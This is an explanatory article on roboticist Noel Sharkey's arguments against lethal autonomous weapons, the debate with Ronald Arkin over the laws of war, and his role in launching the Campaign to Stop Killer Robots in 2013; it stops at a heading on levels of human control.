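# Noel Sharkey and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

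## Who is Noel Sharkey, and why did he call for a ban on killer robots?

Noel Sharkey is an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics at the University of Sheffield in England. Since 2007 he has publicly warned about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now usually called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty to prohibit or restrict such weapons. Sharkey helped launch it in London in April 2013 and contributed an argument about what computers can and cannot do in war.

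He had held research and teaching posts at Yale, Stanford, Essex, Exeter and Sheffield. According to a biography from the Russian International Affairs Council, the public knew him better as the head judge, from 1998, in every series of *Robot Wars*, a BBC contest between home-built fighting machines. His work turned towards the ethics and law of robotics around 2006, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung profile *Noel Sharkey*. At first he worried about such things as robots that look after children. He told Times Higher Education for *Danger, danger* (2009) that he became aware of the military's plans in early 2007 and spent six months reading those of the US Air Force.

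His public warnings began that August with *Robot wars are a reality* (2007), published in the Guardian and reposted in full by the website Almendron. The United States had just sent its first armed ground robots to Iraq. Sharkey raised no special objection to remotely piloted drones, which he wrote carry only the ethical responsibilities of a traditional air strike. He objected to the next step in US planning, which was machines that choose for themselves whom to attack. A US Navy document had proposed avoiding the ethical problem by letting machines target only other machines. Sharkey answered that a robot cannot pinpoint a weapon without also pinpointing the person using it, and may fail to distinguish weapons from other objects. He imagined a robot shooting a little girl who pointed her ice cream at it to share.

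At this point Sharkey was asking only for international legislation and a code of ethics, not a ban. A few months later, Scientific American reported in *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots* that he wanted a global ban until autonomous weapons could comply with the rules of war. By 2012 he was calling for a total ban on their development. This was a significant change, because the ban he first proposed would have ended once the weapons could comply with those rules.

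### Where he draws the line

When a House of Lords committee asked Sharkey to define autonomous weapons in 2023, he started from the one-line American definition of a system that, once activated, can select targets and kill them without further supervision. He considered the delegation of the decision to kill the key factor (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

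Many weapons that fire by themselves pass this test. Phalanx, a close-defence gun on warships, can search, track and shoot without anyone choosing each target. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, also works by sensing and reacting. Sharkey calls these SARMO weapons, for "sense and react to military objects". He accepts them because they shoot at military hardware and armies need the protection, though he notes that they have sometimes gone wrong.

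Sharkey regards loitering munitions as borderline cases and calls them "cusp" weapons. They circle over an area until their sensors pick up something that matches their target. The Israeli Harpy detects radar signals, checks each against a database of friendly ones, and dives on the source of any it cannot match. Its users assume that the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft battery, but it could equally be on the roof of a hospital, and the Harpy cannot detect the difference.

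Sharkey considers MANTIS, a German system that shoots down mortar shells in flight, acceptable as it stands. But he told the committee that, according to the manufacturer's small print, the system could also locate where a shell came from. If it were connected to a rocket launcher, MANTIS could fire back at once, without anyone checking whether the mortar crew had set up in the middle of a village. Its sensors and speed would be the same, but Sharkey would consider it an autonomous weapon because it would be firing at people.

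Sharkey's line therefore depends more on the target than on how automatic the weapon is. One practical advantage is that no government has to give up its missile defences. But the line leaves a rather wide borderline area, because a weapon aimed at a radar station can also kill its crew. Richard Moyes of the British NGO Article 36, who gave evidence beside him, sorted the examples in much the same way. He preferred, however, to put missile defences and loitering munitions into one broad category of weapons whose sensors determine when and where force falls, and then to ask whether the user can still control the result.

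### The argument from the laws of war

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how armed force may be used. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to spare fighters who have surrendered or are wounded. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack that will kill civilians can be lawful, but not if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. People who break these rules can be tried by a war crimes tribunal.

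Sharkey (2012) argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that autonomous weapons fail to meet the laws of war on distinction and proportionality, and leave nobody to hold legally accountable.

Sharkey's argument about distinction began with sensors. Cameras, infrared and lasers may tell a machine that something is a human being, he wrote, but not much else, and British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by putting their hoods up. Better sensors would still leave the problem of definition, because a computer needs fully specified procedures and nobody has specified "civilian" that way. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the definition to common sense, and a 1977 addition to it, Additional Protocol I, in effect defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. A programmer can type "if civilian, do not shoot", as Sharkey had put it in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*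 (2009), but the instruction does nothing unless "civilian" is defined. Even with good sensors and a good definition, a machine would lack a soldier's understanding of the situation around him. Sharkey gave the example of a child forced to carry an empty rifle.

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is how to choose and aim a munition to kill the fewest bystanders once someone has decided to attack. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". Sharkey wrote that near a school with 200 children, the right choice of bomb might mean that fifty die instead of all of them. The hard problem is whether to attack at all. Dead children and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage is itself doubtful if the strike turns the local population against the army that carried it out. Commanders use their judgement to settle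 such questions and are accountable for the result.

A robot cannot be held accountable for what it does. In a book chapter, *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey compared punishing one to threatening to take the door off a washing machine. He drew on *Killer Robots* (2007), in which the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. The commander who sent it can blame the programmer, the programmer can blame the manufacturer, the manufacturer can blame the officials who chose to deploy it, and any of them can claim that someone tampered with it. Two legal scholars, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had already replied that criminal trials are only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on them might block machines that would spare civilians. Sharkey answered in the 2012 paper that many more civilians could be in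 danger without accountability, though neither side had much evidence for its prediction.

Sharkey thought serious people believed such weapons could obey the law because their picture of AI owed a lot to science fiction. He devoted much of the paper to the vocabulary that reinforces this picture, borrowing the term "wishful mnemonics" from the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott. For example, a researcher labels a piece of code UNDERSTAND and comes to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that.

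Sharkey's main exhibit was the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who, with US Army money, had designed software to keep an armed robot within the laws of war. The design includes guilt:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

V_guilt is a single number that rises with each perceived ethical violation, and the machine relies on human input to identify violations. Once the number passes a fixed threshold, Max_guilt, the set of lethal actions open to the robot (P_l-ethical) is empty and the weapon stops firing. Sharkey pointed out that a thermostat cuts off the heating in the same way, and that if Arkin had written "weapons disabler" instead of "guilt", nobody would have credited the robot with a conscience. He is surely right about the word, but a program with a silly label might still stop the robot from firing when it shouldn't.

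Sharkey thought existing procedures would not catch these weapons in time. A robot is not a weapon until someone arms it, and that may be a simple last step, as it was when the US Air Force put missiles on its Predator surveillance drone. He thought the NGO coalitions behind the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) had a more promising method. Those treaties went ahead without the United States, Russia or China.

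### The marines and the coffin

Sharkey's example to the Lords best shows what he means by battlefield awareness. US marines in Afghanistan had caught a group of insurgents in an alleyway and raised their guns to fire when they saw that the men had a coffin with them. The marines took off their helmets and bowed their heads while the insurgents went by. Sharkey thought that an autonomous weapon would probably have killed the whole group.

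An engineer would naturally respond by adding a rule against firing on people carrying a coffin. Sharkey replied that all insurgents would then carry coffins. Once the enemy works out an exception that a machine always applies, they can use it as a disguise. A false coffin would fool soldiers too, but probably not for long, because they would notice how many funerals there were. The rule would also cover only coffins. Patrols will meet other situations that nobody has listed, and Sharkey thinks the number of these may be infinite.

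Training a system on examples does not obviously help. Developers test a trained system on new cases, but these come from the same domain as the training cases, as when they test a chess program on a new game of chess. War has no such fixed domain, and an opponent looks for moves outside the training domain.

The story is a weaker legal argument than it looks. It is far from clear that the law obliged the marines to hold their fire, because a fighter does not obviously gain protection by attending a funeral. They showed mercy, or respect for the dead. So the story supports the view that soldiers need room to refrain from lawful killing more than the view that a machine would break the law.

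Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate* describes an episode that fits the legal point better. David Sullivan, a US Air Force colonel whom Sharkey quotes in the 2012 paper, had ordered the countdown to a missile strike on a group of men when he noticed that two were doing push-ups and sit-ups. In years of watching Taliban units, he had never known them to exercise, so he had the identification checked again. The men were American soldiers, and he stopped the strike with minutes to spare. Probably no one would have thought to write a rule about push-ups in advance.

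### Arkin's objection

The same episode can also support the other side's argument, because people had started a countdown to kill their own troops. Arkin's argument begins with human error and cruelty. His 2010 paper, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, cited a survey of US troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants or needlessly damaging property. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

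Arkin argued that a robot might do better. It doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when identification is uncertain, and it feels no fear or anger. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and a robot need not do the same. Arkin thinks this tendency helped cause the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could also carry better sensors than human eyes, combine more sources of information, and report crimes by the soldiers next to it.

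In a 2013 essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin described his own prototype, which he had tested only in simulation, as baby steps. He expected machines to outperform soldiers in narrow missions eventually, "but not soon and not easily". He later gave room clearing and perimeter protection as examples of such missions. He supported a moratorium but thought an outright ban premature. He measured robots against human soldiers rather than perfection, and thought there might even be a moral duty to use a robot if it would kill fewer civilians than the soldier it replaced.

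Sharkey replied that Arkin's software depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. The software itself cannot tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. He wrote that laws also need interpretation, as any judge would confirm, so a machine that followed every rule to the letter would still not act as an ethical person does. A robot that feels no anger also feels no sympathy. If soldiers behave badly, he argued, it makes sense to spend the money on training and supervising them.

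Most of this is an argument against the technology of 2012, and Arkin had already conceded most of it. His claim was conditional, so showing that the technology is not ready yet does not refute it. Even Sparrow, who wants a ban, granted in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged, though he still concluded that such targeting was wrong. The better answer to Arkin is to ask how anyone would establish, before a war, that a machine behaves better than a soldier, a question Sharkey took up later.

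### What better AI has changed

The reporter who interviewed Sharkey for Scientific American summarised him as saying that computers could not do something as simple as pick a cow out of a barnyard scene, which phones can now do. TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots* reports that he told a meeting in London that distinguishing friend from foe was at least fifty years away. In 2012 he allowed only that machines might gain some limited visual discrimination, in constrained circumstances, within fifty years, but they did so in well under fifteen.

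Sharkey's premise that sensors can detect a human being and little else is out of date. His premise about definitions needs restating. A system that learns from examples needs no written definition of a civilian, but somebody still has to label the examples, and a person's appearance does not determine the label. As Moyes told the Lords, even carrying a gun does not automatically make someone a lawful target. Sharkey's suspicion that human-level common sense might be beyond computation also looks much less plausible than it did, though he allowed in a footnote that some unforeseen event could change his mind.

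Recent weapons suggest that recognising a target does little by itself to protect civilians. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow described a Russian drone with a widely available Nvidia chip that killed three Ukrainian civilians in the summer of 2026. It flew towards a petrol station, recognised the propane tanks and crashed into them. The drone was very good at finding propane tanks but took no account of who was standing near them. Sparrow doubted that it counted as fully autonomous, since people had picked both the station and the kind of target. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test two years earlier with drones that had no need to distinguish between targets, because they were set to destroy anything in a given area.

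Sharkey's other premises never depended on the cow example. Better models will handle more surprises, but an enemy will keep inventing new ones, so the coffin problem will shrink but not disappear. A future system might well make proportionality judgments that experienced commanders find reasonable. There would still be no agreed measure to check those judgments against, and someone would have to be responsible for them, so proportionality becomes a question of accountability. Accountability depends on how much the users leave open, however clever the machine is. It is easy to blame someone who aimed a drone at a petrol station, but much harder to blame someone who released one over a province for a week.

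The difficulty of testing autonomous weapons has become the strongest part of the case. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, after which Moyes's NGO is named, requires states to review new weapons for legality. Sharkey supports these reviews, but he told the Lords that only about twelve states are capable of them and that there is no formal method for testing an autonomous weapon. A laboratory can measure the energy of a missile, but it cannot show how an autonomous system will behave on a battlefield against another side's systems, because nobody has been able to include those in the simulation. Arkin's comparison between robots and soldiers needs that evidence, so his "if" is hard to establish. No army tests its recruits against every situation either, but Sharkey had observed in 2012 that a machine can go wrong in ways that no human would, and an army may own thousands of copies of the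 same machine.

Sharkey told Times Higher Education in 2009 that the danger lies in people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill. Machines do not need superintelligence to pose this danger.

### Four academics in Sheffield

A month after that interview, Sharkey and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) at the end of a meeting in Sheffield. The others were Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund; Peter Asaro, a philosopher then at Rutgers; and Sparrow, from the bioethics centre at Monash University near Melbourne. *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013) recalls that the four had read one another's papers and found that they shared a worry about armed robots, and that they met in September 2009, one of them by electronic link. The Moral Machines blog post *Is an International Treaty needed to limit robotic weaponry*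 (2009) says the meeting lasted two days.

What they asked for was modest in form and broad in content. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) the founders called on the international community to start a discussion, urgently, about arms control for military robots. They wanted it to consider:

- the potential of such robots to lower the threshold of armed conflict;
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people";
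- limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states;
- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons;
- a prohibition on robot space weapons.

Much of this concerns ordinary drones, though in 2007 Sharkey had treated drone strikes as no worse than traditional air strikes. In 2010 ICRAC held a larger workshop in Berlin, where a majority voted for a longer statement and 21 participants signed it. The signatories wanted at least one person to be responsible and legally accountable for every decision to use force. They allowed exceptions where automation was long customary or where there was a compelling case that it protected human life from immediate threats. They still wanted limits on remotely controlled drones. The NGO coalition of 2013 took up only the prohibition on autonomous weapons.

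## What part did Sharkey play in founding the campaign?

ICRAC raised the idea of a prohibition in 2009, but established NGOs showed hardly any interest for the next two years. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was following the issue for *"Lost" Causes* (2014), her book about why campaigners adopt some causes and neglect others. In its opening pages, which she posted on the blog Duck of Minerva, she describes how leading disarmament campaigners reacted to the subject in 2009. Many were bemused, and pointed out that people in war zones faced far more serious threats and that nobody had yet deployed these weapons. One of them said, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." As late as spring 2011, no NGO had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda.

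Some individuals were keener than their organisations. In March 2008 Richard Moyes, then at the charity Action on Armed Violence, expressed interest in campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons. He found little support there, according to *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), a study of how disarmament campaigns form. Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work to ban landmines, called for a ban in a journal article in April 2011. She later said she had learned of the weapons while writing about drones, and the discovery had made her determined to talk to NGOs about a campaign. Moyes left his job in 2011 to found Article 36 with Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the coalition against cluster munitions. Article 36 called for an international ban in March 2012.

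### The meeting in New York

Human Rights Watch, a large international NGO that had helped bring about the landmine and cluster munition treaties, moved more slowly. Mary Wareham, the advocacy director of its arms division, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the subject appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011. Staff passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency". Wareham recalls in *Passing the Baton* that in October 2012 Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists from a handful of NGOs to discuss the matter, and they agreed to set up a campaign. It had no money, staff or website.

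The campaign's launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), places this meeting in New York on 19 October. It credits the founding to seven of the nine NGOs on the first steering committee but does not name the seven. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date the meeting to 17 November and name seven founders, but three of them were not on that committee. October is almost certainly right, since Wareham and Article 36 also give it. It is harder to establish who the founders were. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's list is the only one with names, and it does not include ICRAC.

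Wareham's interview suggests that Sharkey joined a coalition whose aim others had already agreed. Once the NGOs had agreed to campaign, she said, her colleagues talked to groups they knew from the cluster munitions work and eventually invited him to join. She was recalling events from more than four years earlier, though, and ICRAC may have had some contact with the founders before then. Peter Asaro, one of its vice-chairs, later described a disarmament summit in New York that same October as a turning point.

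### A report and a column

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case for banning fully autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* argued that these weapons would be unlikely to comply with the laws of war on the most common kinds of battlefield, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for what the weapons did. The report also said that machines feel no compassion for their victims and that autocrats could use them against their own people, according to the summary Human Rights Watch (2013) issued at the launch.

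Sharkey and his colleagues had already made most of these arguments. But the day the report came out, Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that it was a watershed, mainly because Human Rights Watch had published it. She thought the organization had the standing to persuade other NGOs to join, and that a full report showed it was committing staff and thought to the issue. She also thought the report made the case more precise. Earlier critics had tended to confuse autonomous weapons with drones, whereas *Losing Humanity* classified weapons by how much control a person has over each attack and focused on the danger that fully autonomous ones pose to civilians.

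Article 36 also welcomed the report, but in *Killer robots debate gets serious* it warned against tying the case too closely to what robots can and cannot do. This sensible warning applied to Sharkey at least as much as to Human Rights Watch, because his particular contribution was the technical argument, the part of the case that better technology was most likely to weaken.

Sharkey backed the report in a Guardian article on 3 December, *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped* (2012). He assured readers that this was not science fiction and that nobody was talking about Terminators. These were the same "mindless robots" he had warned them about in 2007. He complained that five years after his call for legislation, governments had still not begun to discuss the matter with one another. He now wanted them to prohibit the weapons.

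Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. For up to ten years, it generally allowed the department to develop or use fully autonomous systems only if they delivered non-lethal force, but senior officials could waive the restriction. Human Rights Watch called this in effect the world's first moratorium. Sharkey called it clearance to develop the weapons when he introduced his column in ICRAC's *The rational approach to the inhumanity of automating death by machines*. Both descriptions fit the policy, because it restricted the weapons but also gave officials a way to approve them.

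### Who did what

The first steering committee had nine members. Five were international organisations:

- Human Rights Watch;
- ICRAC;
- the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams chaired;
- the Pugwash Conferences, which work mainly against weapons of mass destruction;
- the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

The other four were national groups: Article 36 from Britain, the Association for Aid and Relief from Japan, Mines Action Canada, and IKV Pax Christi from the Netherlands. Nearly all had worked on landmines or cluster munitions, or had leaders who had. ICRAC was the newcomer, less than four years old and made up largely of academics.

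Human Rights Watch supplied the coordinator, Wareham, and Article 36 organised the launch in London. The campaign gave journalists a list of spokespeople and the subject each would cover. Williams would explain why NGOs were coming together. Steve Goose, the head of Human Rights Watch's arms division, would argue that a ban was necessary and achievable, and Nash would discuss British policy. Sharkey, as chair of ICRAC, would speak about the technology and its ethical implications.

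### Two days in London

The launch began on Monday 22 April 2013 with a conference at Amnesty International UK's Human Rights Action Centre. About 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs attended, according to Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). ICRAC had nine people on the list of participants, more than any other group, though five came from a single university in Leeds. Goose thanked three people for organising the day, all of whom worked for Human Rights Watch or Article 36.

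Williams opened by recalling that the landmine campaign had held its first NGO conference in London twenty years earlier. Sharkey's job was to explain what fully autonomous weapons were. He told the audience that ICRAC's members had written academic papers while he worked with the media, and that most of the time it had felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel", which was why he was so pleased that NGOs were getting involved.

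He then gave six reasons for concern. Three were the familiar ones of distinction, proportionality and accountability. On accountability, he added that some commanders had told him they did not want weapons they would have to answer for. The other three were about how the weapons would change war. High-tech countries might think of wars as bloodless, though civilians would still die. There would be an arms race, since 76 countries already had drone technology. The United States was also talking about swarms, and since each side would keep its programs secret, nobody could know how they would react when they met, and they might start a conflict by accident.

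Goose also listed the legal and technical objections, but he expected the moral argument to prevail because people recoil from the idea of a machine deciding to kill. He called this the "ugh" factor and said it had worked before, when states agreed in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before anyone had used them widely.

The campaigners found in the workshops that they still had much to work out. Sharkey and Moyes led the workshop on technical questions. People there broadly agreed that humans must keep control over attacks, but Moyes reported that they had probably raised more questions than they answered. The topics listed for further research included where to draw the line between banned and permitted weapons, and how to verify a ban. Another problem was how soon to say the weapons would arrive. In McVeigh's Guardian article *Killer robots must be stopped, say campaigners*, Sharkey had said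 they would be available within the decade, while Article 36 told the press in *Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Launch in London* (2013) that armies could deploy them in the next twenty years. Wareham reported from the communications workshop that the campaign needed a better answer.

The campaign launched publicly the next morning with a press conference at the Frontline Club. Nash chaired it, and Williams, Sharkey and Goose spoke. In its launch statement, the campaign demanded that states adopt a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty as well as national laws and other measures. Because the ban would cover development as well as use, it would restrict laboratory research, and the campaigners had just listed the difficulty of separating forbidden research from related work that nobody objected to.

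Sharkey's contribution to the statement was surprisingly military in tone. He explained that killer robots were computer-directed weapons, not self-willed Terminators. He said that using them against an adaptive enemy in unanticipated circumstances would be "a grave military error", because people can hack, jam, spoof or fool them. He was blunter in person, according to Conor Fortune, a journalist and human rights activist who covered the launch in *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (2013). Fortune quoted him as saying that delegating the decision to kill to robots was "morally wrong" and that failing to prevent it was "morally outrageous".

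At lunchtime the campaigners moved to Parliament Square with a human-sized talking robot called David Wreckham, which handed out bumper stickers to tourists. They then delivered a letter to the prime minister, David Cameron. Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) lists ICRAC, Amnesty International UK, the Methodist Church and the Quakers among the signatories. They asked the government to make its policy clear and to work for a treaty. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, but Article 36 objected that they had never defined control. Under a loose definition, a weapon might count as controlled if somebody ordered its deployment and then left it to choose its own targets.

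The Ministry of Defence responded through the media that it had no plans to replace skilled personnel with fully autonomous systems, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*. The ministry added that a human operator oversees the Phalanx gun even in automatic mode. That afternoon the campaigners briefed a cross-party group of parliamentarians. Lord West, a retired admiral, said he found the idea of AI doing the targeting "quite abhorrent" and wanted to make it illegal worldwide, according to Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013). Another peer, Lord Harris, advised the campaigners to keep autonomous weapons distinct from drones.

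### Who started it?

Sources credit different people with founding or leading the campaign. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* calls Williams its leader. Human Rights Watch, in its staff profile *Stephen Goose*, names Goose and itself as co-founders in 2012. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that Sharkey and Wareham launched the campaign, although Sharkey arrived late according to their own interview with Wareham.

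Article 36 says it was the first NGO to call for a ban, which is true only if ICRAC does not count as an NGO. The campaign lists ICRAC among its international NGOs, and ICRAC's founders had put a prohibition forward for discussion in 2009. Article 36 says its call built on ICRAC's work. Sharkey had called for international legislation in 2007 and, within months, for a conditional ban. But he was not the first, since Carpenter dates the earliest calls by scholars to 2004.

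The early campaigning had not achieved much, however. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter writes that other campaigners "virtually ignored" ICRAC until Human Rights Watch took up the cause. She calls people like Sharkey, who try to persuade the world to accept a new rule, norm entrepreneurs, and argues that they are always necessary but rarely sufficient. In her account, a few well-connected organisations decide which causes get attention, and smaller groups follow them. For autonomous weapons, she sees the first sign of change in a September 2011 speech by Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the decisive one in *Losing Humanity*. By mid-May 2013, 29 organisations had joined the campaign.

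Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen dispute this. They point out that Kellenberger also asked his audience to consider whether such weapons might spare civilians, so he was hardly urging a campaign against them. Human Rights Watch had not acted on its memo until Article 36 spoke out, so in their view the large organisation followed the small one, partly to keep control of the issue. They give much of the credit to a small circle of professional campaigners, including Moyes, Nash and Wareham, who had moved from landmines to cluster munitions and were ready for a new cause.

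The order of events supports them on Article 36, though it can't prove that rivalry was the motive. It is also a reason not to give the report too much weight, because the coalition had formed a month before the report came out. But Human Rights Watch had called that meeting, so Carpenter's larger point about powerful organisations still holds.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are less convincing when they suggest that ICRAC preferred regulation and that the NGOs chose a ban instead. Sharkey had called for prohibition in his 2012 paper, months before the New York meeting, and the launch statement describes ICRAC as a supporter of a ban.

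On either account, ICRAC could not have built the coalition by itself. Asaro acknowledged this at the London conference, saying that when the four founders set up ICRAC, they looked at the landmine treaty and realised they would need NGOs, but had only "a very sketchy idea" of what NGOs were about. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 knew whom to invite, how to run a steering committee and how to approach governments.

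The campaigners lacked the kind of evidence they were used to. Laura Boillot of Article 36, one of the three organisers of the London conference, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that much of the work on landmines and cluster munitions had been presenting the victims' perspective. Autonomous weapons had no victims yet. The campaign needed a roboticist to explain what the machines would do and why they would go wrong, far more than the landmine campaign had needed an expert on mines. Sharkey had been giving that explanation in public for more than five years.

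## What did Sharkey do as a spokesperson in the press, at the UN and in Parliament?

After the launch, Sharkey continued to explain autonomous weapons to the public, and he also explained them to diplomats and the House of Lords. He had already written an article called "March of the killer robots" when he told Times Higher Education in 2009 that he courted media attention because the military was using unmanned vehicles to kill as well as to watch.

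### Killer robots in the press

In August 2013 the Irish republican newspaper An Phoblacht featured Sharkey in *Killer robots – It's not science fiction* as a Belfast-born spokesperson for the campaign. He said the weapons were well into development and that the Americans were looking at swarms of robots with perhaps one person watching them. According to the newspaper, he also said that robots still could not tell humans from vehicles, let alone combatants from civilians. If it reported him accurately, he went further than in his own 2012 paper, where he accepted that sensors might at least detect a human being. The newspaper added that Britain and the United States had tested jets that could find and destroy targets with no human input. The two aircraft it named were demonstrators that never entered service.

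In 2017 he wrote an article for the magazine New Internationalist to dispel five myths about autonomous weapons. He also traced their history and described how the campaign had kept the subject "on the table" at the UN since 2014, according to the online bibliography Civil Resistance.

In August 2018 the technology site Verdict interviewed Sharkey and listed his three main reasons for a ban. The first was that delegating the decision to kill to a machine is against human dignity. The other two were the familiar objections about distinction and proportionality. The list left out accountability, which had been central to his 2012 paper, and included dignity, which had not been among the six reasons he gave campaigners in London. Adding dignity was sensible because better sensors do not weaken that objection. But it took him outside his own field, and he pointed out that many moral philosophers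 were discussing the idea.

He also made an argument that applies even if the robots follow their instructions exactly. In revolutions such as those in Egypt and Russia, he said, soldiers have often refused to fire. A government with armed robots would need only a roomful of programmers, whom it could force to comply. Arkin had counted a robot's lack of anger as an advantage, but a robot that reliably follows orders will also carry out inhumane ones.

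Sharkey had to spend part of these interviews correcting the impression given by the campaign's name. He told Verdict to expect autonomous but conventional-looking tanks, submarines and drones, not Terminators. He said he had nothing against autonomous systems in general and would most like armies to spend the money on bomb-disposal robots.

Opponents accused the campaigners of hyperbole. Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor* defends them and notes that ICRAC's mission statement never mentions science fiction. Some supporters were also uneasy about the phrase "killer robots". Paddy Walker, a recent co-chair of Human Rights Watch's London committee, told the Lords in 2023 that the organisation's 2012 report was "rather pejoratively named". The phrase could also distract from other concerns about AI. Lord Holmes recalled in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* that when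 he and other peers published a wide-ranging report on AI in 2018, the press wanted only a line about killer robots destroying humanity.

The name still caught on. UN News, the UN's own news service, wrote in *UN meeting targets 'killer robots'* (2014) that lethal autonomous weapons were "better known as" killer robots. The name probably won the campaign more attention than any technical term would have, but also made the campaigners easier to dismiss.

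### The scientists' call

Since Arkin was also a roboticist, diplomats had reason to ask what the rest of the field thought. On 16 October 2013 ICRAC published a call for a ban signed by 272 computer scientists, engineers, AI experts, roboticists and people in related professions from 37 countries. In *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots*, Sharkey (2013) urged governments to start international talks before it was too late. The best-known signatory today is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern machine learning. ICRAC's list of countries includes the United States, Israel, Iran and South Korea, but not Russia or China.

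ICRAC had probably been collecting names for some time, since the web page with the full text, *The Scientists' Call* (Sauer 2012), is dated eleven months earlier. The signatories called for a prohibition on the grounds that there was no clear scientific evidence that robots had, or would have in the foreseeable future, the abilities the laws of war require. They did not claim that a machine could never obey those laws, but their argument put the burden of proof on those who wanted the weapons. Some signatories were less careful in their own comments. Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh said that the weapons "will violate the Geneva Convention".

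A petition shows that many experts agree with it, but not that most do. This one was well timed, because a month later the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were to consider whether to take up the subject. The parties, who meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts the following May.

### Debating Arkin in Geneva

Sharkey and Arkin presented their opposing views in March 2014 at a meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held for experts and officials from 21 states. On 13 May they debated at a CCW meeting that 86 governments attended. The programme, in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*, gives the debate's title as "The pros and cons of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems).

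The campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2014), gives the fullest account in *Report on Activities*. Arkin called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain" and again supported a moratorium but not a ban. Sharkey repeated his objections about distinction and proportionality.

He also attacked Arkin's assumption that a single country would use the weapons in limited circumstances. Sharkey expected large investments, mass proliferation and the unpredictable encounters between machines that he had warned of in London. In his summary for the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), he had argued that supporters of the weapons wrongly expect their own state to keep its lead. He thought other states would acquire them, then develop counter-weapons and counter-counter-weapons. This is a better reply to Arkin than most of what Sharkey had written in 2012, because it could be true even if Arkin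 succeeded in building a well-behaved robot. However, it was a prediction, and in 2014 he had only the history of other weapons to support it.

Every question Wareham records from that session went to Arkin. Nobody spoke for a while after the chair opened the floor, and then Jody Williams asked Arkin when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. Sierra Leone's delegate asked him why he was so optimistic about machines that could take human life. A Chinese delegate, speaking personally, worried that people were designing "even more lethal ways of killing".

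She was not a neutral observer, and the experts who spoke the next day were much less supportive of a ban. Marco Sassòli, a law professor at Geneva, thought one could assume that computers would someday distinguish civilians from combatants. Matthew Waxman, whose argument about accountability Sharkey had answered in 2012, called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate.

The delegates agreed most on "meaningful human control", the idea that a person must understand and be able to limit what a weapon attacks. Sharkey credited the term to Article 36 in his summary for the ICRC. At both meetings, he added a way to describe how much control a person has.

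### Five levels of control

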